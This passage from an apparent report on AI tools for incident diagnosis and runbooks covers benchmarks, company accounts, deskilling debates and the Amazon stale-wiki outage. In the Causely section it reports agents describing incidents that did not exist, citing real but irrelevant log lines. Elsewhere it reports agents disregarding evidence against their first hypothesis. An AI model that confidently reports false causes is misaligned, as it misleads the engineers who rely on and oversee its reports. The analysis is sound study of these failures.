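The low accuracy is weak evidence of how well models diagnose when they have the telemetry. A report that customers couldn't attach files contains nothing that points to a load balancer, and a human expert with the same text could not have named it reliably. The result is better evidence of what models do when they have too little information. In the 375 checked answers, they declined to name a cause only 16 times. The grading counted each of those as a wrong answer, so choosing a model by this score favors one that guesses.

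Tran and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 five similar past incidents, much as Google's Incident Hypothesis draws on earlier cases. The BERTScore for causes rose by about one point at GitHub and by less than a tenth of a point at Google Cloud. Because BERTScore can reward a wrong cause, gains this small are almost no evidence of whether the diagnoses improved.

### An incident that did not exist

Every case so far involved a real fault, but the survey in Carrier Management found that many of the alerts on-call engineers receive need no action. Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Causely*, tested what AI agents do when nothing is wrong. The researchers all work for Causely, which sells a product that gives AI agents a continuously updated map of a system's components, dependencies and likely causes of trouble. Their study compares agents with and without that product.

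The test system was a demonstration shop made up of 24 small services. Four agents without access to Causely's product each answered three questions about the shop while it was healthy. One question was whether there were any incidents. For the other two, the agents were told that the checkout service had raised an alert for high errors, and were asked what was affected and what the root cause was. Two of the agents, OpenAI's Codex with a small GPT-5.4 model and the operations agent HolmesGPT with Claude Sonnet, each described a non-existent incident in two of their three answers. The other two agents never did.

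The false explanations were based on real observations. Codex found refused connections in the checkout logs and traced them to a restart of the product catalogue, which had happened 74 minutes earlier and no longer mattered. HolmesGPT's connection test failed because a command-line tool was missing from its own working folder, but it concluded that the checkout service was not responding and went on to describe the damage to other services. In another run, it blamed real certificate errors that were unrelated to checkout.

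A responder checking these answers would find the log lines they cite, but to see the mistake she would have to notice when the restart happened or realise that the test had failed on the agent's side. Links to the source data, like those Google attaches to its alerts, would help her check the timing but might not reveal that a missing tool had caused the error.

The vendor's explanation is that raw telemetry gives an agent no signal to stop, so the agent keeps searching until something looks like an incident. All four agents did spend more effort on the healthy system than on the broken one. Yet Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, searched the longest, at nearly six minutes a question, without inventing anything. The wording of the questions may matter as much, because two of the three included a claim that there was a problem, and an agent that accepts that claim will look for a cause.

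With access to Causely's product, invented incidents fell from four in twelve answers to one in twelve. The company also reports that accuracy in root cause diagnosis rose from 75% to 100%, or from nine correct answers to twelve. These tiny samples come from the seller's own test with a single type of injected fault, so they show that invented incidents occur but not how often.

### What newer models do better

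The Waterloo models are far weaker than those of late 2026. *Blast Radius Bench*, from the monitoring-software vendor Edge Delta, includes both generations. Each model must reconstruct how a failure spread from one component to the next, and its answer is scored from 0 to 1. Qwen 3 (32B), the best of the Waterloo models, scores 0.301, while Claude Opus 5.5 scores 0.643 and GPT-6 Astra scores 0.726.

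On Edge Delta's *RCA Bench*, where a model has to find the code change responsible for an incident, GPT-6 Astra solved all 108 trials, and Gemini 4 has since matched it. The trials included harmless changes that looked like the cause and incidents that no code change had caused. The best models can therefore reject an obvious but wrong explanation and recognize when no code change is responsible, at least when they have access to the evidence they need.

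Diagnosing a running system is harder, because the evidence keeps changing and the model must decide what to look at. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 failures in live systems run by Kubernetes, which starts, stops and restarts programs across a group of machines. An agent can query logs, metrics and traces, and change the system. It submits a diagnosis in its own words and then attempts a repair. A model grades the diagnosis against nine yes-or-no questions, and its verdict matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. Software checks whether the system has recovered.

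Clark and colleagues ran each problem three times in a quiet system and three times with noise. The noise consisted of brief, harmless disturbances, such as a program that crashes and restarts by itself.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis, quiet | Correct diagnosis, noise | Successful repair, quiet | Successful repair, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 62.6% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
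| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 59.3% | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 38.1% | 40.4% | 41.9% |

These models date from the first half of 2026, and stronger ones have come out since. The best agents still diagnosed about seven failures in ten without a prepared list of alerts or fault types. The Waterloo models had both and did much worse, though the tests differ too much for an exact comparison. The two rows for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show that the agent's design also matters. In October, *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) reported 80 correct diagnoses out of 105 on a smaller set of SREGym faults, without any language-model agent.

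Anchoring is still a problem. Noise lowered every agent's diagnosis rate, and the records of their work show that this was because all of them treated the first plausible anomaly as the failure they were looking for, even when it was one of the harmless disturbances. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the true cause but disregarded it because it did not fit the disturbance the agent was pursuing. Better alerts wouldn't fully solve this, since these agents chose their own evidence.

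The agents also did poorly on faults below the application. In one problem, a disk occasionally failed to read data. In every run, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling, and neither proposed checking the disk. In another group of problems, a brief slowdown made programs retry their requests, and the retries kept the system overloaded after the slowdown had passed. No agent identified both interacting causes. On the 13 problems of kinds that earlier tests had lacked, Claude Code got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 28% of runs without noise and 49% with noise. Noise is unlikely to have helped, so the gap mostly reflects how uncertain results from 13 problems are.

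Longer investigation doesn't necessarily improve diagnosis. On *ITBench-AA*, a test Artificial Analysis developed with IBM that uses saved snapshots of Kubernetes incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 led in May 2026 with 47%. GPT-5.5 scored 46% with an average of 31 steps per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 steps and scored 30% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Models that investigated too long tended to add false causes, often symptoms that had merely appeared at the same time. The Waterloo models padded their lists because they were told to give three hypotheses, but a long search can evidently have a similar effect.

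SREGym also shows that a successful repair is weak evidence for a diagnosis. Agents still repaired the system in 22% to 62% of the runs they misdiagnosed, depending on the agent and the noise. In some of these runs, the agent noticed that the failure persisted and tried another idea. In others, it recognised a symptom and applied a familiar remedy, such as a restart, without understanding why it worked. In a company's incident chat, the second case would look like a diagnosis followed by a recovery, so a model drafting the post-incident review from that chat would have little evidence that the diagnosis was wrong.

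## AI diagnosis in live operations: Anthropic, Datadog and Grafana Labs

SREGym injects faults deliberately, so a diagnosis can be checked against the known cause. After a real outage, somebody has to work out whether the AI tool's diagnosis was right, and few companies publish the answer. Anthropic, Datadog and Grafana Labs have each described particular incidents, but they chose which ones to write about, and all three sell the AI they describe. Anthropic makes Claude, and the other two sell monitoring software that includes AI assistants. Their accounts help show how a diagnosis goes right or wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often either happens.

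### Claude on call at Anthropic

Alex Palcuie works on the team that keeps Claude running. In a talk at the QCon London conference in March 2026, Palcuie described turning to Claude before the monitoring dashboards when an alert comes in. Palcuie also said that Claude does not currently fix Anthropic's incidents, and that the company would hardly be hiring so many reliability engineers if it did.

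The best result came on New Year's Eve 2025, when requests to Claude Opus 4.5 began failing with internal server errors. Palcuie asked Claude Code to investigate, and it had two instruction files. Palcuie wrote the first, which explains how a request travels from the outer servers to the machines that run the model. Teams across the company share the second, which describes the main tables in Anthropic's data warehouse and how to look up the rest.

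Claude searched the last hour of errors and found a crash in the code that processes images. That code had been live for weeks without trouble, so Claude opened some of the failing requests and saw that each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending such requests, and all of them had started that night. Another query returned roughly 4,000 accounts with the same email provider and address pattern, created at nine a minute. The other 3,800 had sent nothing since 28 December. Claude concluded that this was fraud and that Palcuie should stop looking at the errors.

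Palcuie would have filed a bug for the team that owns the code, and would not have called in the account-abuse team on a holiday. The talk doesn't give that team's conclusion, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for 200 new accounts to send 22 images each on the same evening. The accounts explain why the crashes began that night, but the advice to ignore the errors was only partly right, because an honest customer with 22 images would presumably have hit the same bug.

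In a second incident, a Rust program kept crashing. A colleague who had joined the team two or three months earlier and had not yet trained for on-call work pointed Claude Code at the logs. Claude Code returned the file, line number and error message before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of logs by hand. It also found that the crashes affected two unrelated kinds of hardware, so the team didn't need to ask its cloud suppliers. Palcuie considers this fast signal gathering, not yet reasoning about the cause. The error message mentioned a duplicate identifier, and someone still had to find the source of the duplicate.

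Claude did much worse with a failure that happens quite often at Anthropic. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. Servers therefore store intermediate results in a key-value (KV) cache. Without it, they would process the whole text again for every new token, so a text of 1,000 tokens would take 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 steps instead of 1,000. The cache can take up gigabytes and breaks easily. When servers lose it, they must process many prompts again from the beginning, and nobody has set aside the computing power for that.

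On Palcuie's graph of such an incident, requests roughly double when the errors appear, and later both fall together. Each time, Claude concluded that demand had risen and Anthropic needed more servers. The lost cache had caused both the extra requests and the errors. Palcuie has corrected Claude on this six or seven times. A note in Claude's instructions file prevents the mistake on this graph, but Palcuie expects Claude to confuse correlation with cause in "the other 99 situations".

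Palcuie recognised the pattern from seeing the outage many times. A responder without that experience could compare the graph with the number of prompts customers are sending. That number doubles if demand has doubled, but should stay roughly level if the cache is gone and only the servers' own work has doubled. Customers retrying failed requests would make the two cases harder to tell apart.

According to Palcuie, a new member of the team would accept the capacity explanation immediately. This is an experienced engineer's judgement rather than measured data, but few people have described this risk from inside a company that uses the tools every day. The risk also complicates the story of the Rust crash, where the newcomer was faster because he went straight to Claude. A newcomer who does the same during a cache failure has no memory of earlier ones to check the answer against.

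Claude also tends to settle too quickly on one root cause when it drafts post-incident reviews. Palcuie gives it the chat channel, the meeting transcript and a template, and gets back a readable draft that is about 80% finished. But Claude can't know, for example, why nobody ever tested the backup database. The team now instructs it to insert a to-do for a human wherever it is uncertain, and the review isn't official until people have resolved them all. These to-dos don't flag mistakes Claude makes confidently, such as misreading a graph.

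All of this happened by March 2026, and stronger models have come out since. The cache mistake may have gone with them.

### Twelve queries and one right answer at Datadog

Datadog's assistant, Bits AI SRE, investigates alerts by querying a customer's telemetry. In *How we built an AI SRE agent that investigates like a team*, Shan and Ratchford describe how an early version failed on an incident involving Kafka, a system that stores streams of messages for other programs to read. As a program reads from Kafka, it regularly records, or commits, its position in the stream. In this incident, slow commits caused a backlog of messages, which set off the alert.

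The early version ran 12 queries across logs, traces and metrics, then had a model summarise all the results together. One result showed the slow commits, but others contained more alarming material, including critical errors in another service, and the summary named the wrong cause. Shan and Ratchford blame the design, because every extra query lengthened the text to be summarised, and longer texts made the model less accurate or exceeded its input limit. The kind of evidence probably mattered too, since a log line marked "critical" looks more like a cause than a rising line on a graph, just as the payment errors at the online shop looked worse than a slow database.

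Datadog's engineers rebuilt the tool to test possible causes instead of summarising everything at once. It now proposes a cause, runs queries to test it, and keeps or drops it depending on the results. If the results support the cause, the tool looks for what produced it and tests that too. On the Kafka incident, the new version correctly identified the slow commits.

The second stage of the process matters in another of Datadog's examples, in which a program kept crashing and restarting. The early version reported that the program had run out of memory. This was true, but it suggests adding memory, which might only postpone the next crash. The new version also found that abnormally large messages had filled the memory. After considering a memory leak and too many simultaneous tasks as alternatives, it traced the problem to inefficient code for reading those messages and to corrupt files.

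Datadog knows the early answers were wrong because its teams label past incidents with their causes. The company replays the saved telemetry from those incidents to each version of the tool, and a model grades the answers. A label can be wrong if the original investigation was wrong. Shan and Ratchford don't say whether a responder ever acted on the mistaken Kafka summary.

Testing one hypothesis at a time filters out irrelevant errors, but the tool can't test a cause it never proposes. Narrow queries can also miss contrary evidence, and an agent that searches only for support for its current hypothesis may never find it. Some SREGym agents disregarded such evidence even after finding it. It therefore matters a great deal whether the tool keeps considering rival explanations, as it did with the crashing program.

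Datadog says that Bits AI SRE shortens the time to resolve an incident by "up to 95%", which is a best-case figure. Results from one customer, the games company Krafton, show why such claims are hard to interpret. Krafton's average repair time fell from 53.5 minutes to 10.3, according to TechTarget's *Datadog shops*. Krafton gives coding agents access to its Datadog data to help diagnose incidents and to draft runbooks and reviews. But its engineer Junghun Kim credited the improvement to nine years of work on incident response, and said that AI "can still make wrong judgments".

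### Eight minutes against 28 at Grafana Labs

Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* (2026) describes an outage in late 2025, when an alert showed that the company's AI assistant had become slow to respond. While the on-call engineers worked on the problem, Assistant Investigations, a tool then in development, investigated it in the background. Several agents examined metrics, logs, traces and profiles (records of where a program spends its time) in parallel, and compared them with recent changes to the code.

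After eight minutes, the tool reported that a new feature for analysing how customers use the assistant had used up the database's connection pool, the limited set of connections that programs share. The engineers reached the same conclusion after 28 minutes, hence the claim that the tool was 3.5 times faster. An AI model had written the database query that caused the problem. The query had worked in the test environment and passed both the automatic checks and a thorough human review. On the production database, it joined tables without any limit on the size of the result.

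However, the tool's eight minutes end when it produces an answer, while the engineers' 28 end when they are satisfied that their answer is right. In that time the engineers also undid releases and restarted clusters of machines, and they spent most of it working out whether their own release was to blame. A responder would still have had to check the tool's answer. If checking took ten minutes, the total would be 18 minutes, and the speedup would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.6 times.

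The tool gave its conclusion a confidence of 0.91. The engineers' agreement is good evidence that this conclusion was correct, but one incident cannot show whether the tool's confidence scores are reliable. If they are, about 91 of every 100 conclusions with that score should be correct. Even a tool that is right only half the time could have diagnosed this incident correctly, and a company is more likely to write about an incident its tool got right.

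The tool's finding about slow queries is less certain. It listed a set of queries, taking three to four seconds each, as a contributing factor because they held on to connections. They may have contributed, but an overloaded database slows down other queries, so they could also have been a symptom, as the extra requests at Anthropic were. Grafana Labs does not explain how anyone ruled that out. The post does warn that people tend to assume AI output is right because it looks right.

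### Whether the data matters more than the model

Sivko (2026), who works for the monitoring company Coroot, argues in *The hard part of AI root cause analysis* that people blame models for bad answers when the models usually haven't received the data they needed. Sivko divides diagnosis into two jobs. The first is reasoning, which connects the available facts. The second belongs to the harness, which is everything around the model that determines which facts reach it and in what form.

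To test reasoning alone, Sivko had Coroot's software, rather than the model, collect the evidence about one fault and condense it into a text of about 9,800 tokens, which 11 models each received once. The fault was an experiment that deliberately slowed the network between a product catalogue and its database. The evidence could mislead a model because the database times each query until it has sent the last byte of the reply, so a slow network makes queries appear slow even when the database is healthy. To pass, a model had to name the experiment, explain how the problem spread, and recommend deleting both the experiment and the schedule that would restart it.

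Five models passed, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another four identified the cause but left out the schedule or ignored the formatting instructions. Qwen3.6 found the experiment but gave a repair command that would not have run. Only Qwen3 Coder Next was misled into blaming the database, and it recommended a bigger one. The most expensive answer cost about seven cents. Sivko concludes that the reasoning part is "basically solved" but concedes that one incident isn't a benchmark.

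The test was easier than most real incidents in one important way. The prepared text included a named cause, with a record of the experiment starting just as the trouble began. Coroot's software had already picked out the network delay that rose and fell with the slow queries. The models had to choose between this labelled cause and some misleading symptoms. At Anthropic, the logs contain no entry labelling the cache as the cause and the traffic as the effect. Coroot also sells the software that prepares the text, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

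Datadog's Kafka incident supports Sivko's practical advice but not the explanation behind it. The early version had the right evidence in one of the 12 results and still gave the wrong answer, which is a failure of reasoning by Sivko's definition. Datadog fixed it by changing the harness so that the model compared a few relevant results at a time. The problem was too much data rather than too little, and better preparation helped with a weakness of the model.

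In the New Year's Eve case, Claude needed both the right data and reasoning. It could not have connected the crashes with the sign-ups without access to the account data and a guide to the tables. But few people would have thought to include sign-up times in a text about image-processing errors. Claude found them by following one odd result to the next, using reasoning to choose each query. InfoQ's *AI Root Cause Analysis Shifts from Model Reasoning to Context Engineering* makes the general point that an agent can fetch signals nobody planned for, which matters most in new kinds of incidents. Preparing the context in a fixed way is more repeatable and easier to evaluate, and some engineers have abandoned agents for that reason. It is also hard to find out where a group of agents went wrong.

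The cache failures are harder to classify. They look like a data problem, because Claude had the graph but no information about how losing a cache affects it, and one note in a file supplied that information. But Palcuie's complaint is that Claude settled on the obvious explanation without looking for another, and no note can prevent that for every graph. It is unclear from the talk whether Claude could also have looked up the state of the cache. If it could, one query would have supplied the missing fact. The Grafana Labs account doesn't help classify these failures, because the company did not try the same incident with less data or a different model.

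Most of these failures fit somewhere between Sivko's two jobs, in choosing which further fact to look for. A tool can make that choice in advance, as Coroot's does, or leave it to the model. Either way, the responder sees only the facts that were selected. Salter reports that the incident researcher John Allspaw asked at Uptime Labs' Incident Fest what AI dismisses as unimportant when it sifts through the data for a review. The same question applies to a diagnosis. A link to each piece of evidence in a summary shows the responder what the tool used, but answering Allspaw's question would require a list of what it searched and set aside.

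### Who will be able to check the AI

A year of similar outages had given Palcuie the experience to correct Claude, but Palcuie doesn't know where the next engineers will get that experience. If Claude finds an error and recommends undoing a release, an engineer who approves the fix and sees it work may learn little. Junior staff used to practise on such easy incidents, and being woken at night by them made senior staff want to fix the underlying fault.

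Speakers from Uptime Labs, the financial company Chime and the incident-software company Rootly made a broader version of this argument in a discussion at Incident Fest. Under what they call the leftover principle, automation handles the routine work and leaves people with whatever it could not solve. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* reports their fear that the remaining incidents will be harder and that responders will have had less practice, will join after the AI has done the first part of the investigation, and will stay accountable for decisions they are no longer equipped to make. The speakers also cited research in which wrong AI recommendations left people worse off than having no AI.

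Much of this comes from *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Reed applies it to software in *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*. Reed argues that responders need their own mental model of a system to recognise when the AI's account of it is wrong, and that junior engineers who always ask the AI first may never form one. In one of Reed's examples, a team used AI during an incident to translate a small piece of code into Go, a language its members barely knew. The translated code came without tests, the team had trouble reviewing it, and it caused a second incident. Reed estimates that this made the whole episode two to three times longer, but admits that nobody can prove what would have happened otherwise.

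Responders who leave work to an AI can immediately lose familiarity with a service's recent behavior, before their skills fade at all. An engineer who worked on the service last week may notice that a number looks odd today. Great Circle (2026), an incident-management consultancy, points out that an engineer who left that work to an AI has nothing to compare the number with. Even a very experienced engineer would have this problem.

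Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, predicts that the average repair time will fall but complex incidents will take much longer, which companies could test. An invented example shows how both could happen. A company has 90 routine incidents that take 30 minutes each and ten complex ones that take two hours, for an average of 39 minutes. With AI, the routine incidents take ten minutes, but the engineers are out of practice and the complex ones take three hours. The average falls to 27 minutes, so a company that tracks only the average would see an improvement even though its complex incidents take an hour longer.

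Google's reliability engineers take nearly the opposite view. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that "attempting to artificially preserve unscalable manual intervention skills is counterproductive". Their main reason is that companies using AI to write code aim to make up to four times as many changes, and Google does not expect people to keep up by reading each change or repairing each failure by hand. Reviewers who try will tire and approve things without reading them.

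They also expect some old skills to stop working. Undoing the latest release is a standard repair, but if dozens of changes have gone out since the last good version, undoing them all may remove a security fix. Google wants engineers to spend their time setting limits for the agents, checking the reference data used to grade them, and deciding what the agents may do alone. Its AI Operator already repairs minor incidents without approval, but a person must still approve critical operations. Separate software tests each proposed action before it runs, and engineers can halt every agent at once.

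The two sides are partly talking about different skills. Forgetting the command for moving traffic between data centres matters little if reliable software does it, but an engineer who can no longer tell a lost cache from a rush of customers cannot reject a wrong diagnosis. Google's phrase refers to manual intervention, which is closer to knowing the command, but its plan still depends on people who can diagnose. Human experts verify the best of its reference data, and people take over when AI Operator cannot find the cause. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not explain how engineers will stay good at diagnosis if agents do most of it.

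They also disagree about that handover. When AI Operator fails, it posts its whole investigation so that the engineer doesn't have to start over. The Incident Fest speakers describe a responder who arrives late and without context. A full record answers part of that objection, but it also makes the model's failed investigation the engineer's first view of a difficult incident. If the model misread something early on, the record could save time or pass on the mistake, depending on how well the engineer can check it.

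Neither side has measured responders' skills before and after such tools arrived, and each has something to sell. Google builds AI agents. Uptime Labs sells simulated incidents for practice, as does Rootly, Kalache's employer, in partnership with Uptime Labs. In *What is Incident Rust?*, written for Uptime Labs, Mckevitt (2026) uses the name "incident rust" for the loss of fluency in people who have not handled a major incident recently. Google could settle part of the question because it already runs controlled comparisons on real incidents. It could report the hard incidents separately, or have some engineers keep diagnosing routine incidents themselves and compare them with other engineers when the agents fail.

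For now, the usual proposal is to practise on artificial outages, much as pilots train in simulators. Kalache adds that engineers can ask an agent to explain its steps, but doubts that this replaces doing the work. PagerDuty, which sells incident software, thinks the comparison with pilots is limited because an instructor can rehearse a known event like an engine failure, while serious software incidents seldom repeat and the work left for people changes each time the agents improve. Engineers could also practise on real incidents by writing down their own diagnosis of some routine alerts before opening the AI's, which would also show how often the two disagree.

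## Instructions drawn from stale documents: Amazon in 2026 and AI-drafted runbooks

AI tools also advise engineers, and much of that advice comes from existing company documents. In March 2026, Amazon acknowledged that one of its recent outages involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A model that drafts a runbook from old guides can make the same mistake, and every responder who opens the runbook then gets the bad advice.

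### What happened at Amazon

Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week. In one, on 5 March, customers could not check out, open their accounts or see prices for six hours. The article's headline links this crash to the advice from the old wiki, but Amazon doesn't say which outage the advice contributed to, so it may have been a different one.

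Amazon also disputes the cause, calling it "unrelated to AI" and blaming its own systems for letting a user error do more damage than it should have. The outage apparently required both the advice mentioned in the headline and the weak safeguards Amazon describes. Amazon has a commercial reason to prefer its version because it sells AI tools to engineers.

The accounts differ on the other outages too. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for a meeting on 10 March. The first version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, and someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon replies that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. Rogelberg (2026), also citing the Financial Times, describes the meeting as mandatory, while Amazon calls it a routine weekly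 review.

Accounts also differ on new approval rules. The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* reports that engineers will need additional approvals, and quotes Dave Treadwell, who runs the technology behind Amazon's shop, promising "controlled friction" for changes to the shop's most important parts. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. Both could be true if the approvals apply to all critical changes, whether or not engineers use AI to make them.

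Amazon has not published the advice or the wiki page, or said whether the engineer was handling an incident or doing routine work. Someone who read the page directly might have made the same mistake. But a wiki page usually shows when it was last edited, and an old one often mentions teams or tools that no longer exist. When an AI tool turns such a page into new advice, the reader loses those signs of its age unless the tool shows the source and its date.

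### How a model drafts a runbook

*FixItFlow*, a system from researchers at Microsoft and two other organisations, writes troubleshooting guides from past incidents (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026). It first collects resolved incidents with at least six comments from engineers. It then strips out formatting, automatic messages, duplicates and very short comments, which cuts the text by 35 to 40%. A model summarises each incident, groups similar ones and writes a three-part guide covering the symptom, diagnosis and repair.

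The system can lose useful facts when it selects comments. It treats comments of fewer than 25 characters as uninformative. "Didn't work" has 11 characters, so a filter based on length alone would keep a failed command but delete the note that it failed. When there is too much text for the model, the system prioritizes shorter comments so that it can cover more incidents. A long comment explaining when a repair is safe may therefore be among the first removed.

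Other tools start from existing runbooks. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, describe an assistant for an engineering team at AWS. When a ticket arrives, software picks five passages from the team's documents and passes them to the model. It uses a method called maximal marginal relevance, which tries to avoid choosing five passages with the same content. In the standard formula, each candidate passage gets this score:

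λ × (similarity to the ticket) − (1 − λ) × (similarity to the closest passage already chosen)

The AWS team set λ to 0.2, which gives variety four times the weight of relevance. Suppose the software has already chosen one passage from the right runbook. The next passage in that runbook has a similarity of 0.9 to the ticket and 0.8 to the chosen passage, so it scores 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.46. A passage about another service has similarities of 0.5 and 0.2, so it scores 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.06, and the software picks it because its score is higher.

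The AWS assistant once recommended checking a log file that did not exist, because it had generalised from another service's runbook. A reviewer caught the mistake. D'Antonio and Xie do not trace it to the search setting that favours variety, but that setting makes the assistant more likely to mix material from different services' runbooks.

Suppose the online shop asks a model for a runbook on a slow stock database. The draft has four steps:

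1. Search the checkout log for "payment session expired".
2. Look for slow queries in the database's query log.
3. Rebuild any missing index.
4. Restart the database's live copy.

The runbook's first step, a search for an error message, comes from an old ticket, and developers have since reworded the message. The search now finds nothing, so the responder concludes that checkout is healthy. If the command had failed outright, the responder would at least have known that something was wrong with the instructions. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI in network and computer operations, gives a logging change as an example of how a runbook becomes stale.

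The second step comes from the recommendation service, which uses a different database and stores its query log elsewhere. The third step, rebuilding an index, worked during the outage, but it can stop the shop from recording new orders. The colleague who rebuilt the index used an option that avoids this, but mentioned it only on a call. The fourth step names a server that now does another job. All four steps look equally reliable because the draft doesn't show where any of them came from.

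*FixItFlow* prohibits invented commands. Every command must be copied exactly from an engineer's comment, and if an engineer mentioned a restart without giving the command, the guide has to mark the command as missing. The rule is in the model's instructions, and the paper does not make clear whether separate software enforces it. An obsolete command would still pass, because an exact match shows only that somebody once wrote it.

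Of the 26 engineers who rated the resulting guides, 61.5% gave one of the top two marks out of five for clarity, but only 42.3% for factual accuracy and 23.1% for completeness. Unnikrishnan and colleagues report that incidents with a linked guide ended in less than half the usual time. That figure does not show that the generated guides shortened incidents, and familiar problems are both more likely to have a guide and easier to fix.

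Guides written by people contain many faults that a model can copy. In *StepFly*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2025) had researchers and reliability engineers mark up 92 guides from nine Microsoft teams line by line. Unclear or imprecise instructions made up 37.4% of the faults, and problems with database queries made up 27.2%. The most common query problem was a fixed value, such as the time range of an old incident, left in a query meant for reuse.

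### Choosing a runbook means choosing a diagnosis

A responder has to decide what kind of failure she is dealing with before she can choose a runbook, and the runbook then determines what she looks at first. At 19:08 on the evening of the shop's outage, two runbooks fit the alert about failed checkouts:

| | "Payment failures" | "Slow checkout" |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Count the payment errors | Open the trace of one failed order |
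| What she sees | 1,200 errors a minute | A long wait for the stock database |
| Second step | Check the payment company's status page | List recent changes to the slowest service |
| What she sees | No reported fault | The database change at 18:40 |
| Third step | Move customers to the backup company | Undo the change |
| Result | No improvement | Orders recover |

The 1,200 errors fit the runbook she has chosen, but the slow database produces them too, so the count doesn't establish which explanation is correct. She can determine that from the trace.

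She should open a trace before trying the payment runbook unless she is more than 85% sure that the payment company is at fault. This assumes that the only other possible cause is the database. If she starts with the payment runbook and the database is at fault, she loses 17 minutes, as she did that evening. Opening a trace takes three minutes, which she loses only if the payment company is at fault. If the probability of that is p, starting with payments wastes an average of 17 × (1 − p) minutes, and starting with the trace wastes 3 × p. The two are equal when p = 17/20, or 85%.

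Nobody knows p that precisely at 19:08, but whoever writes the runbooks could put the trace at the top of both. Nothing in particular would lead a model to do this if it drafts each runbook from a separate set of old tickets, because tickets about payment failures mostly record what people did once they knew payments were the problem.

A runbook that doesn't fit the incident well can also mislead people. In the AWS trial, a rogue internal library that no document covered caused one incident. The assistant retrieved a loosely related runbook on dependency problems, which was little help. The engineer solved the problem by intuition and wrote a new runbook afterwards.

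The order of steps within a single runbook also matters. Mao and colleagues describe a Microsoft guide for drops in a service's availability. Engineers first look for a known error, then for a recent code change, and finally for trouble in another service that theirs depends on. In about 72.7% of the incidents, only the last check found the cause. An engineer who follows the guide in order checks the most likely cause last, and never reaches it if an earlier check matches by coincidence, because a match ends the procedure.

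The last check can mislead too. The engineer measures the correlation between the two services' availability and, if it is high, passes the ticket to the other service's team. But the correlation is the same whichever service failed first, and it would also be high if a third service had brought down both.

Mao and colleagues rewrote the guide so that AI agents could run all three checks at once. Across the seven guides that allowed this, running steps in parallel cut the time by about half on average. The procedure still stops as soon as one check produces a conclusion, so a quick but wrong match can prevent the others from finishing.

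### Models that follow the instructions

*StepFly* is the system that ran those checks. Before an incident, a model converts the guide into a map of its steps and the conditions that lead from one to the next. It also turns each long database query into a template with blanks for details such as the time of the incident. During the incident, a scheduler gives each step to an agent and uses the result to choose the next one. This way, the agent doesn't have to keep track of the whole procedure or rewrite the queries.

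Mao and colleagues tested *StepFly* on 15 guides and 80 past incidents. A run succeeded only if the agent took the right path through the guide and reached the right conclusion. They compared it with ReAct, one of the workflows in the Waterloo experiment, and with TaskWeaver, in which one agent plans and another writes code.

| Model | ReAct | TaskWeaver | StepFly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.3% | 80.0% | 94.4% |
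| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 72.5% | 92.5% |
| Grok-3 | 72.5% | 80.6% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61.3% | 68.1% | 84.4% |

These models are now well out of date, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes with any of the three methods. The scores also depend on good instructions. Experienced engineers had revised all 15 guides before the test, and each incident came with its matching guide. The experiment shows that a model can follow a sound, well-chosen guide. It doesn't test guides that are stale or belong to a different problem, though an agent that follows instructions faithfully would presumably follow a stale guide too.

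Microsoft teams now use a prototype that starts automatically when an incident arrives. Mao and colleagues report that it has cut the median time to mitigation by about 34%, but they do not describe the comparison behind that figure.

The AWS trial tested a system that also tried to improve the runbooks. The trial ran for 17 weeks, with eight engineers and 232 tickets. In the first eight weeks, the assistant only answered tickets. In the next nine, a second agent compared each first answer with what the engineers had done, treated any difference as a gap in the runbooks, and suggested an edit.

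Across the whole trial, D'Antonio and Xie's weekly figures do not support the promising fall in resolution times they see. Tickets from automatic alarms stayed open for an average of 4.2 days in the first phase and 4.7 days in the second. According to the weekly tables, engineers proposed 28 runbook changes in the first phase and 21 in the second, after the agent started suggesting changes. The text, however, gives 28 for the whole trial. The agent may still have helped, because the engineers had twice as many tickets in the second phase and the trial had no control group.

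D'Antonio, Xie and Guo (2026), in *Operational Runbooks as Living Documents*, found that the collection grew from 57 documents to 78 over the 17 weeks. The share of direct commands, such as "restart the server", fell by 23.2%, while words such as "may" and "likely" became 9.7% more frequent. D'Antonio and colleagues do not interpret these changes as better or worse writing. An added "may" could make a step vaguer or mark a condition the old version left out.

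The team built nothing to find and remove obsolete text, so the assistant can still retrieve old passages. D'Antonio and Xie also warn against letting an agent read its own feedback, because this can reinforce a bad solution. The same could happen when a company feeds AI-written post-incident reviews back into its runbooks.

### Checks before the next outage

Four checks could catch a bad step before a responder follows it. The evidence for them is thin:

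| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss | Evidence from these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
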